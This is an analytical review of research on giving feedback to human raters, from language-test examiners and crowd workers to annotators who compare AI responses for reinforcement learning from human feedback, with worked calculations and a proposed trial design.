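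Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, randomly assigned 93 people with no rating experience to get individual feedback once, twice or not at all. The feedback significantly reduced raters' severity or leniency, and Huang and Chen report that it helped raters maintain this improvement. It also helped those who got feedback once maintain a reduction in misfit. Huang and Chen don't report the same for those who got it twice, so the second round may not have been worth the extra effort.

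A comparison group without feedback is important here. A rater who looks very strict in one session may just have had weak essays or a bad day, and will probably look less strict in the next session even without feedback. A study that gave everyone feedback could mistake this change for improvement.

Improvement from practice can also be mistaken for an effect of feedback. *Rater training*, a controlled study, examined frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a shared standard. Repeated practice at rating made people more accurate than a control group, and feedback on their practice ratings improved accuracy further.

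Experienced raters seem to benefit less than beginners. *Investigating the effect of classroom-based feedback on speaking assessment* (2022) found this among raters of spoken language, and warned that the effects of training might fade unless it continued throughout the rating period. Davis (2014) studied experienced teachers who scored language-test responses. Training increased agreement, but the teachers' severity and consistency were already up to the standard of real tests in the first session, before they had any training or had seen the rubric. Davis suggests that the example responses in that session may have been enough to bring them to that standard.

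Averages can hide large differences between raters. Elder, Barkhuizen and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating rater responses to an online training program for L2 writing assessment*, studied a program that let raters practise and monitor their own scoring. The same team had reported positive results from rater training in 2005, but they found that raters varied considerably in how receptive they were to this program. *Re-training writing raters online* compared online training with face-to-face sessions and found only small changes. The online group may have become slightly more consistent, while the face-to-face group's scores varied slightly more than before.

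*Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* advises giving raters feedback immediately after they rate, citing 2011 work by the language-testing researcher Ute Knoch. Raters seldom receive such prompt feedback in practice. *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) attributes this to the effort of preparing the feedback, and proposes using software to select the responses on which feedback is given. Expert comments on crowd work are rare for much the same reason.

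### Telling graders whether they are too generous

Telling raters only which way they tend to err is a kind of feedback that takes much less work to give. *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes* (Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues, 2013) tested this in a free online course on interaction design, where each student used a rubric to grade five classmates' projects. Staff had also graded one of the five, but students didn't know which.

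The experiment included 756 students who had completed the second of five assignments. When students in the feedback group graded the next assignment, they saw a message above the form saying that their earlier grading had been "too high", "too low" or "just right". The message depended on their grade for a single submission, which counted as "just right" if it was within 10 percent of the staff's grade. The control group saw a blank space.

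Kulkarni and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of students' grades for each staff-graded submission and compared each sample's median with the staff grade. The average difference was 6.77 percent of the total marks with feedback and 7.74 percent without. Most assignments were worth 35 points, so the feedback brought the typical grade about a third of a point closer to the staff's, which is less than the grading scale's smallest step of half a point.

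The gain may be small partly because the control group also got feedback. Before grading each assignment, every student practised on submissions that staff had already graded, and saw the staff grade with an explanation. Students practised until they came close to the staff grade or had graded five submissions. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a three-way message to a fairly thorough system of visible gold.

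The reported significance (p < 0.01) may also be overstated. The test has 4,998 degrees of freedom, which suggests 5,000 observations. But if 756 students each graded one staff-graded submission on each of the three remaining assignments, there would be fewer than 2,300 real grades. The round number suggests that the test counted simulated samples as data, and researchers can generate as many of those as they like.

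Attrition could also matter. In that run of the course, 1,960 students submitted the second assignment but only 1,156 submitted the third, and students who didn't submit couldn't grade. Kulkarni and colleagues don't compare dropout in the two groups. But a short message about grading seems unlikely to make many people quit a course, and all 55 students who commented on it welcomed it.

Disagreement among staff also limited how much closer students' grades could usefully get to staff grades. When three staff members graded each of 50 submissions in a later run of the course, a typical staff grade differed from the average staff grade by 6.7 percent. Staff had different opinions about, for instance, how far a storyboard should commit to a particular design, so a student whose grades moved closer to one staff member's could have been moving away from another's.

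Improving the rubric may have helped more than the messages did. Students nearly always disagreed on the same questions that staff disagreed on (a correlation of 0.97), so the wording was a likely cause. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced vague words such as "interesting" and split up double questions such as whether a prototype was "complete and functional". Grading error fell from 12.4 percent in the first run to 9.9 percent in the second, which used the new rubrics. The two runs had different students, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but a better rubric helps every rater without anyone having to track individual errors.

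### Opinions that affect labels

Some raters apply a rule differently depending on whether they agree with what they are reading. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2018) designed a way to measure this. Workers label the wording of statements on ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, as biased or neutral, with two statements on each side of every topic. They then say how strongly they agree with a central claim about each topic. Hube and colleagues expected people to see statements they agreed with as neutral.

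Suppose workers who support capital punishment call 70 percent of the statements in favour of it neutral, while opponents call 40 percent of the same statements neutral. Workers are supposed to judge only the wording, so the two groups should give similar answers. The 30-point gap therefore measures how far opinions affect the labels, and nobody has to decide which statements are neutral to calculate it. The gap doesn't show which group is more biased, though, because both could be equally far from a fair reading, or one group could account for the whole gap.

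Hube and colleagues suggested making workers aware of their biases. In 2019 they tested reminders and personalised nudges, and concluded that the bias could be reduced. According to the review of earlier work in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), workers with strong opinions produced biased labels in the same experiments, and experienced workers were affected too.

A general reminder to be fair is an instruction, whereas feedback would tell workers how their own labels differed by topic, for example that they had called eight of ten statements on their own side neutral but only three of ten on the other side. Kluger and DeNisi's theory is a reason to word such a message carefully, because workers who feel accused of prejudice may think about themselves instead of the next statement.

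In *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, Duan, Ho and Yin (2020) had 331 Mechanical Turk workers decide whether political statements were factual or opinions. The task has an answer key from the Pew Research Center, but people tend to call a statement factual when it suits their side. Some workers did the task alone, while others saw a partner's answer and could discuss it for up to two minutes. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who worked alone, people whose partner shared their politics and people whose partner didn't (p = 0.193).

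With only 47 politically mixed pairs, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The pairs also exchanged fewer than three messages per statement on average, so they had little chance to change each other's minds. Nobody told them which answers were right, so a worker who found a partner's reasoning strange never learned whether the partner was right.

### Judging whether a person or a model wrote a text

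Some tasks have a true answer, but people have to rely on their impressions of quality to judge it. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a person or a language model had written each of five passages. The passages were stories, local news articles or recipes, and the models were GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). Without training, workers were right 57.9 percent of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9 percent when it was GPT-3, which is no better than guessing.

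Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of training with new workers, using only GPT-3:

- Instructions told workers to look for repetition and factual mistakes, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style.
- Examples gave workers three practice passages. After each guess, they saw the right answer and an explanation of the clues.
- Comparison worked like the examples, but showed a human and a machine text with the same opening side by side.

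Each kind of training had 390 workers, and nobody had to pass a test to continue. Accuracy was 52 percent with instructions, 55 percent with examples and 53 percent with comparison. Only the gain from examples was significant (p < 0.003, d = 0.25). Comparison required the most reading and cost the most, at $2.25 per worker versus $1.75 for examples and $1.25 for instructions.

Clark and colleagues stress that no method helped reliably across all three kinds of text. With examples, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points on stories, 6.2 on recipes and 1.9 on news, and none of these gains was significant on its own. But they set a strict cutoff of 0.0033 because they made many comparisons. A rough calculation from their figures, not in the paper, puts the p-value for stories at about 0.003, so that gain must have narrowly missed the cutoff. The same method gives p ≈ 0.1 for the difference between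 the gains on stories and news. The results therefore fit a small benefit on every kind of text about as well as a benefit on only some.

Training changed how people judged the text more than it changed their accuracy. In samples of 150 comments, the share of remarks about content rose from 25 to 50 percent after training with examples, while remarks about form, such as spelling and tone, fell from 47 to 33 percent. People were also less likely to say that a human had written the text (56 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent without training).

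They also became more confident. The share of answers marked "definitely" rose from 50 to 65 percent, while accuracy rose only five or six points, so a requester who judged the training by their confidence would have greatly overrated it.

Agreement between raters would have been just as misleading. The group with the highest Krippendorff's alpha, 0.11, read the instructions and then judged stories, and its members were right 50 percent of the time. The instructions may have led them to look for the same unhelpful clues.

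These figures describe text from 2020, and GPT-3 is far weaker than the models of 2026. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the training experiment with current models. The result would be hard to predict, because current models make fewer of the mistakes that the explanations pointed out, but many people now read AI-written text every day and may have learned to recognise its patterns. Either way, a requester would have to rewrite the training as models changed, which isn't necessary for a lesson on where to draw a box around a face.

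### Is disagreement an error?

All of this research has to take a position on what disagreement between raters means. Language testing has traditionally treated it as mostly error. Two candidates with equally good English should get the same score, even if one of them has a stricter examiner. On this view, feedback should move raters towards a shared standard, and it succeeds if agreement rises.

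The opposing view is that people disagree because they see things differently, and that the labels should record this. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* describes two sources of disagreement about whether a comment is toxic, which Aroyo and colleagues distinguished in 2019. People bring different experiences and preferences to the comment, and the comment or the instructions can be ambiguous. Better instructions can remove the disagreement that comes from ambiguity, but removing the rest means discarding some people's honest answers.

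*Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations* argues that majority votes already do this. After suspected spammers were removed, only 0.09 percent of workers agreed with the majority on every comment they rated. Even infrequent disagreement could produce a figure this low, since a worker who agrees with the majority 93 percent of the time has less than a one in a thousand chance of doing so on 100 comments in a row. Stronger evidence is that programs trained in the usual way predicted the majority's label more accurately than they predicted individual workers' labels.

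Either bias or better knowledge can often explain the same disagreement between raters. Kulkarni and colleagues found that students graded projects from their own country 3.6 percent higher than projects from elsewhere, even though they didn't see anyone's name. If the students were favouring their compatriots, feedback should discourage it. But they may have understood better than foreigners did why an app would be useful where they live, in which case correcting their grades would lose knowledge that the other graders lacked.

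Whether feedback should push raters toward agreement sometimes depends on what the ratings are for. An immigration test has to give each candidate one score, so raters need a common standard even if it is partly arbitrary. A company that wants to know how many people a joke would offend needs to know how much raters disagree. Suppose 30 of 100 raters find the joke offensive, and 20 of them change their answers because they are told that most people disagree. The company would conclude that the joke offends 10 percent of people, when it still offends 30 percent. The same risk arises when annotators choose between AI responses.

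Requesters who want to preserve differences of opinion can still give feedback, as long as it doesn't tell raters what to conclude. They can point out that a rater missed the second half of a post, used the scale backwards or gave different answers to the same item on different days.

Repeated items also help to show how much of the disagreement is carelessness. Assume that each rater has a settled yes-or-no opinion on every item, and that all raters slip equally often and at random. The share of items on which two raters' settled opinions differ is then

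(disagreement between raters − self-contradiction) / (1 − 2 × self-contradiction)

If two raters disagree on 30 percent of items and each contradicts their own earlier answer on 5 percent, their settled opinions differ on 0.25/0.9, or 28 percent, of items. Feedback that made them more careful would barely reduce the disagreement. If each contradicts their own earlier answer on 25 percent, their settled opinions differ on only 0.05/0.5, or 10 percent, and most of the disagreement is noise. Raters who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are, so repeated items should appear well after the originals.

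Raters with settled opinions may still have misread the instructions. To test this, the requester could explain the relevant rule to a random half of the raters, without saying how it applies to any particular item, and then have everyone rate new items. If disagreement falls only among the raters who got the explanation, the instructions were probably unclear. If it stays the same, the raters more likely understood the rule but disagree about how it applies.

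## Whether the gains carry over to preference judgments about AI responses

Companies that train chatbots often ask annotators to read two or more responses to the same prompt and choose the best one. These preference judgments are partly factual, like identifying a bumblebee, because a response can contain mistakes, but the requester also wants an opinion, as in essay grading.

### How a choice trains a model

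The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where "feedback" means annotators' judgments of the model's responses, not feedback given to the annotators. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of its responses, and a second program, the reward model, learns from their choices to score responses. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce responses that score higher, with a penalty for differing too much from the version they started with. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the choices directly.

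Annotators' habits can affect many more responses than the ones they saw. If they tend to pick the longer answer, a model trained on their choices may learn to give long answers to everyone.

### What annotators hear about their work

In 2022, the team behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on preference judgments, used a shared chat room to answer annotators' questions about unusual cases. They also tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), which quotes their account, they said openly that they were training the model to match their own preferences.

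More recent papers describe a more formal process. In *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, annotators ranked four responses to a prompt or scored single responses from 1 to 5. Every annotator began with 100 items that experts had already labelled. They then received individual reports, discussed their errors in a group, and could continue only if they agreed with the experts often enough. During the main job, senior reviewers spot-checked each batch and sent feedback to annotators whose ratings looked inconsistent or unjustified.

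For *SafeTutors* (2026), annotators looked for 11 kinds of risk in the responses of AI tutors. They first studied a safe, an unsafe and a borderline worked example of each kind. They then labelled 15 or 30 practice items and discussed their disagreements, which the online workers did through a shared document. Annotators had to match at least 80 percent of the known answers in practice before they could start the main task.

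Other projects try to avoid teaching annotators what to like. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a calibration step for 16 annotators who compared long research reports. The step was meant to give them the same understanding of the criteria without enforcing a single "correct" taste, and they could decide how much each criterion mattered.

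All the annotators in the PLLuM and SafeTutors projects went through the same steps, so neither project can show whether feedback improved anyone's judgment. Both also turned away people who agreed too little with the experts, which by itself raises average agreement. *ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.72 between two people who judged whether AI answers met a user's known preferences. But Yang and Liu measured it after the two people had calibrated on the same 30 answers, so it doesn't show how well the two would agree on new ones.

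A requester can also deal with disagreement after collecting the judgments, without giving annotators feedback. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected judgments from more than 6,400 people and left the most disputed comparisons out of reward-model training. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that training usually treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Their method uses the votes to estimate how reliable each annotator is, and gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree. This method costs much less than writing comments, but like a majority vote, it can't correct a mistake that most annotators share.

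### Parts that can be checked and parts that can't

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Humans Help LLMs* that a preference judgment usually has no true label, because people can legitimately prefer different responses. But some of the reasons for the overall choice can still be right or wrong.

Suppose a user asks what year countries signed the Montreal Protocol and requests a one-sentence answer. Response A is a friendly paragraph that gives the year as 1989. Response B is a curt sentence that gives it as 1987. Anyone can verify that B has the right year and follows the instruction, but nobody can verify whether it is too curt.

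The table below matches parts of a preference judgment with the earlier experiments that seem most relevant. The last column is inference, since participants in those experiments were never asked to choose the better of two AI responses.

| Part of the judgment | How to check it | Relevant earlier finding | What feedback might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | Look them up | Expert examples raised web-search accuracy from 48 to 61 percent | Get annotators to check more thoroughly |
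| Explicit instructions, such as a word limit | Compare the response with the prompt | Workers drew slightly better boxes with visible gold, perhaps because they took more care | Reduce slips |
| Whether code runs | Run it | None of the experiments involved code | Little, if software can run the tests |
| Tone and length | No answer key | Individual feedback made novice language examiners less severe or lenient | Bring annotators closer to the requester's taste |
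| Values, such as how much risk to accept | No answer key | Discussion with a partner did not make political labels detectably more accurate | Little, or replace annotators' values with the requester's |

Correcting annotators on the checkable parts of a response might also change how much weight they give those parts. In Budak and colleagues' experiment, training on incivility made workers more likely to call any post uncivil. Similarly, annotators who are repeatedly corrected for missing wrong dates might start choosing the response with the most accurate dates even when it doesn't answer the question. This is a guess, but a requester who corrects only factual errors should watch for it.

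Asking about each part separately makes such changes easier to see. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had 599 people compare messages that an AI agent might send for a user. Participants marked whether each message leaked private information and whether it left out something necessary, then said which message they preferred. Afterwards, they saw an AI-generated list of the information in each message, with no indication of what belonged there, and could revise their answers. The list resembles a reference answer but contains no answers to copy.

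Pairs of annotators agreed on leaks 78 percent of the time and on omissions 76 percent of the time, but kappa was 0.56 for leaks and only 0.12 for omissions. Annotators marked omissions in 16.5 percent of messages, so they would have agreed 72 percent of the time by chance. They also couldn't see the emails and notes that the agent had read, so they could usually spot an omission only if the other message included the missing detail. Showing annotators the emails might fix that problem, but feedback would not.

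Developers increasingly use software to judge the parts of a response that can be checked. Liu, Shi and Sun discuss methods that reward a model for answers a program can verify, without an annotator. If this trend continues, human annotators will mostly judge tone, length and values, where the evidence that feedback helps is weakest.

### Less noise or a different winner

Reward models usually rely on a formula for how people choose, called the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score r, which stands for how good annotators find it. The chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

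P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(rA − rB)))

Here b is how closely annotators' choices follow the scores. They choose at random if b is zero and almost always choose the higher-scoring response if it is very large.

Suppose A scores 0.5 higher than B. With b = 1, annotators choose A 62 percent of the time. If feedback makes them more careful and b rises to 2, they choose A 73 percent of the time. The labels contain less noise, but annotators choose A more often than B in both cases.

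Now suppose the feedback persuades annotators that B is better, so the difference in scores becomes −0.5. With b still at 1, they choose A only 38 percent of the time, so the model will now learn to write responses like B.

A requester who measures success by agreement with an expert auditor could count either result as an improvement. If the auditor prefers A, extra care raises agreement from 62 to 73 percent, and if the auditor prefers B, persuasion raises it from 38 to 62 percent. The larger increase comes from persuading people to change their answers, and it would be just as large if the auditor's judgment were poor.

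Repeated items can help distinguish extra care from persuasion. If annotators choose independently each time, extra care raises the chance that they make the same choice twice from 53 to 61 percent, while persuasion leaves it at 53 percent. The reward model can't separate the two, because doubling b has the same effect on choices as doubling the difference in scores, so more careful annotators would be fitted as people who like A more strongly.

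### Teaching people which path to prefer

As of late 2026, no experiment appears to have randomly assigned some annotators to receive feedback on their comparisons of AI responses, then tested all the annotators on new comparisons without help. The closest experiment, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), used a simple computer game.

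In the game, a van moves around a grid, losing points for each move, collecting coins and earning 50 points for reaching its destination. Participants watched pairs of short routes and said which they preferred. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get them to follow one of two rules: choose the route with the higher score so far, or choose the route with the higher possible final score, which also counts what the van could still earn from where it stopped. The rules can lead to different choices, because a van that detours for coins may have a higher score so far but a lower possible final score than one that drives towards the destination.

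The researchers tried several ways of influencing people's judgments, each with a randomly assigned control group. The simplest displayed the relevant numbers next to each route. In the training experiment, people learned to calculate the number, saw a detailed example and judged 12 practice pairs. After each pair, they found out whether they had followed the rule correctly and why. They then judged 50 new pairs on an unfamiliar map without feedback. Another experiment gave the same training but tested people on a different game, with a spaceship and new scoring. The last experiment changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one that hinted at a rule, such as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"

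| What people got | People per group | Choices that fit "score so far" (control → influenced) | Choices that fit "possible final score" (control → influenced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers on screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training with feedback | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| The same training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| A different question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

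Training made people follow the score-so-far rule much more often, and the effect carried over to the new game. It carried over more than the bird and painting experiments would suggest, probably because a rule like "add up the points" applies to any game with points. The test came right after the training, though, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Training on the other rule did not carry over. People in that group found it harder to stay focused, and the control group already followed that rule 73 percent of the time, which left less room to improve.

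The evidence for the other rule is weak even in the original game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the rise from 68.8 to 75.4 percent is significant, but their test treats each choice as independent, and each group's choices came from only ten people. By a rough calculation not in the paper, even a correlation of 0.05 between choices by the same person would more than triple the variance. The 22-point gain on the score-so-far rule would still be clear, but the 7-point gain could easily be due to chance.

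It is also unclear how much the corrections contributed, because no group did the practice without them. In the test, trained participants answered questions such as "which path has the highest score so far?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The new question requires a calculation rather than a preference, and some people would have answered it correctly without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also replaced participants who failed comprehension or attention checks, so the results come from people who had understood the game.

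The most worrying result for anyone who gives feedback on preferences is that training made some people follow a rule they only half agreed with, which their choices alone would not have revealed. In a survey afterwards, people who had learned the score-so-far rule rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those who had learned the other rule rated their agreement with that rule at 6.3.

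Following the rule more closely also did not always produce a better reward model. In the original game, choices from people trained on the score-so-far rule led to comparatively poor results, even though the software assumed that people used exactly that rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical weakness of the rule, which can prevent the software from identifying the scoring system people have in mind.

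This evidence comes from routes with known scores. A chatbot's response has no such score, so a requester who wanted to train annotators the same way would first have to decide what makes a response good.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Before trying to change people's preferences, a requester should find out how stable they are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If all the comparisons were equally difficult, people would have chosen their usual favourite about 80 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). People were less consistent when they had originally called a response only "slightly better", so the researchers used only the "much better" judgments to test models.

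This amount of variation makes it hard to test annotators against an expert. Suppose that on every item 80 percent of careful people prefer the same response, and the expert is one of them. A careful annotator will agree with the expert only 68 percent of the time. On a 20-item test with a pass mark of 75 percent, about two in three careful annotators would fail. (This calculation is new, but it uses the same kind of model as *How Humans Help LLMs*.) Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking annotators' consistency with themselves instead, which doesn't penalise unusual but stable tastes.

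Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the answers annotators give are not real preferences. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, they looked for pairs of very similar exchanges rated by the same person. Of 683 such pairs, 20 percent had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful various prompts were, the figure was 36 percent of 673 pairs. But the PluriHarms prompts were less alike, and in some pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so some of the differences in scores are reasonable.

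Some of the contradictions are hard to defend. One person rated a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" three times, and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version of the request. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave conflicting scores to an identical exchange. They concluded that in 25 the person had no real preference, and that in 14 the person had made one up on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. In one of those 14, a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got scores of 87 and 54 from the same person, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive.

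These causes call for different kinds of feedback. An annotator with no opinion about a greeting needs a "no preference" button rather than a correction. One who can't decide whether neutrality is a virtue might benefit from a clearer rubric, but the requester would then be making the decision. Only annotators who misread the response or the task are in the situation that most of the experiments on feedback were designed for. Ghafouri and colleagues suspected such misreading in four of the 44 cases.

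Inconsistency also affected annotators' overall judgments. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who gives nearly every prompt a 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict annotators may look reliable partly because of how the scale works. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. But their result suggests that if feedback about inconsistency led those annotators to quit, the requester's preference data would reflect a stricter definition of harm, even if nobody had changed their mind.

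Measuring the finished reward model may not reveal such problems. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences, and that training reward models on the resulting errors did not visibly change the standard measures of quality. A requester who relied on those measures could miss both the harm from bad feedback and the benefit of good feedback.

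### Experts who still disagree after training

Annotators may be inconsistent because they lack expertise. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four AI models to made-up messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rubric, rating practice responses and discussing why their scores differed. Each then rated every response on eight five-point scales.

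The psychiatrists agreed very little. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales, and anything below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor. They disagreed more about responses to suicidal thoughts than about responses to attention problems (p = 0.02), so agreement was lower where mistakes could do the most harm.

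Raters agreed least on whether a response set proper boundaries and was clear about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In an interview, the strict rater said a response could earn a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient rater was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested getting professional help.

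Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different but coherent clinical philosophies, and that averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds. The interviews support this conclusion for the boundaries ratings. It is less certain for the potential harm scales, because the paper first describes 5 as the best score on every scale but later treats a high harm score as a bad sign. The strict rater therefore considered the responses either more dangerous or safer than the other raters did, depending on which description is correct.

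The study had no group that skipped the calibration session and no ratings from before it, so it can't rule out that the session helped somewhat. Still, a fairly typical session was not enough to bring the psychiatrists into agreement. A longer one might have brought their ratings closer, but on boundaries at least one of them would have had to give up a considered opinion.

Part of this disagreement would disappear if the rubric separated questions of fact, which can be checked, from questions of policy, which can't. The three psychiatrists would almost certainly agree on whether a response reminds the user that it comes from an AI. A requester could decide once for the whole project whether every response should include that reminder, instead of leaving three people to answer the question 360 times in different ways.

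### The trial that would answer the question

A trial of feedback for preference annotators would need all the features of a good retention test, including random assignment and a delayed test without help. It would also need a way to tell whether annotators' judgment had improved or they had only learned to follow the feedback.

In one possible design, three groups practise on the same comparisons, knowing that somebody is checking their work. The first group gets no feedback. The second learns about factual errors, missed instructions and code that doesn't run, but not which response to choose. The third also learns which response an expert preferred and why. The difference between the second and third groups would show what the expert's opinion adds.

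The test items should include responses with planted errors, since these have an answer key, and some comparisons should appear twice, several days apart. Most of the remaining items should come from real users who have already chosen between the two responses. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting preference data from ordinary users this way. Users' choices are a good standard for tone and length, because the response is for them, but a poor one for facts, because people who ask a question often don't know the answer.

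If feedback improves judgment, annotators should catch more of the planted errors, contradict themselves less and agree with users at least as often as before. If they agree more with the expert but less with users, they have probably learned the expert's taste. The researchers should also ask annotators how much they agree with what they were taught, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did.

Users will contradict themselves too, so some of them should judge the same responses twice. If users pick their own favourite only 80 percent of the time, even an annotator who knew every user's favourite would match the users' recorded choices only 80 percent of the time.

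The trial would not need to be very large. Suppose annotators agree with users on 65 percent of comparisons, their underlying agreement rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points, and each person judges 40 test items. A rough calculation made for this reference suggests that about 52 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. If 85 percent return for the delayed test, as in the nutrition experiment, the researchers would need to recruit about 184 people. That is fewer than the 599 who contributed to *PrivacyAlign*, and a company that already employs preference annotators could run the trial as part of the annotators' normal work.
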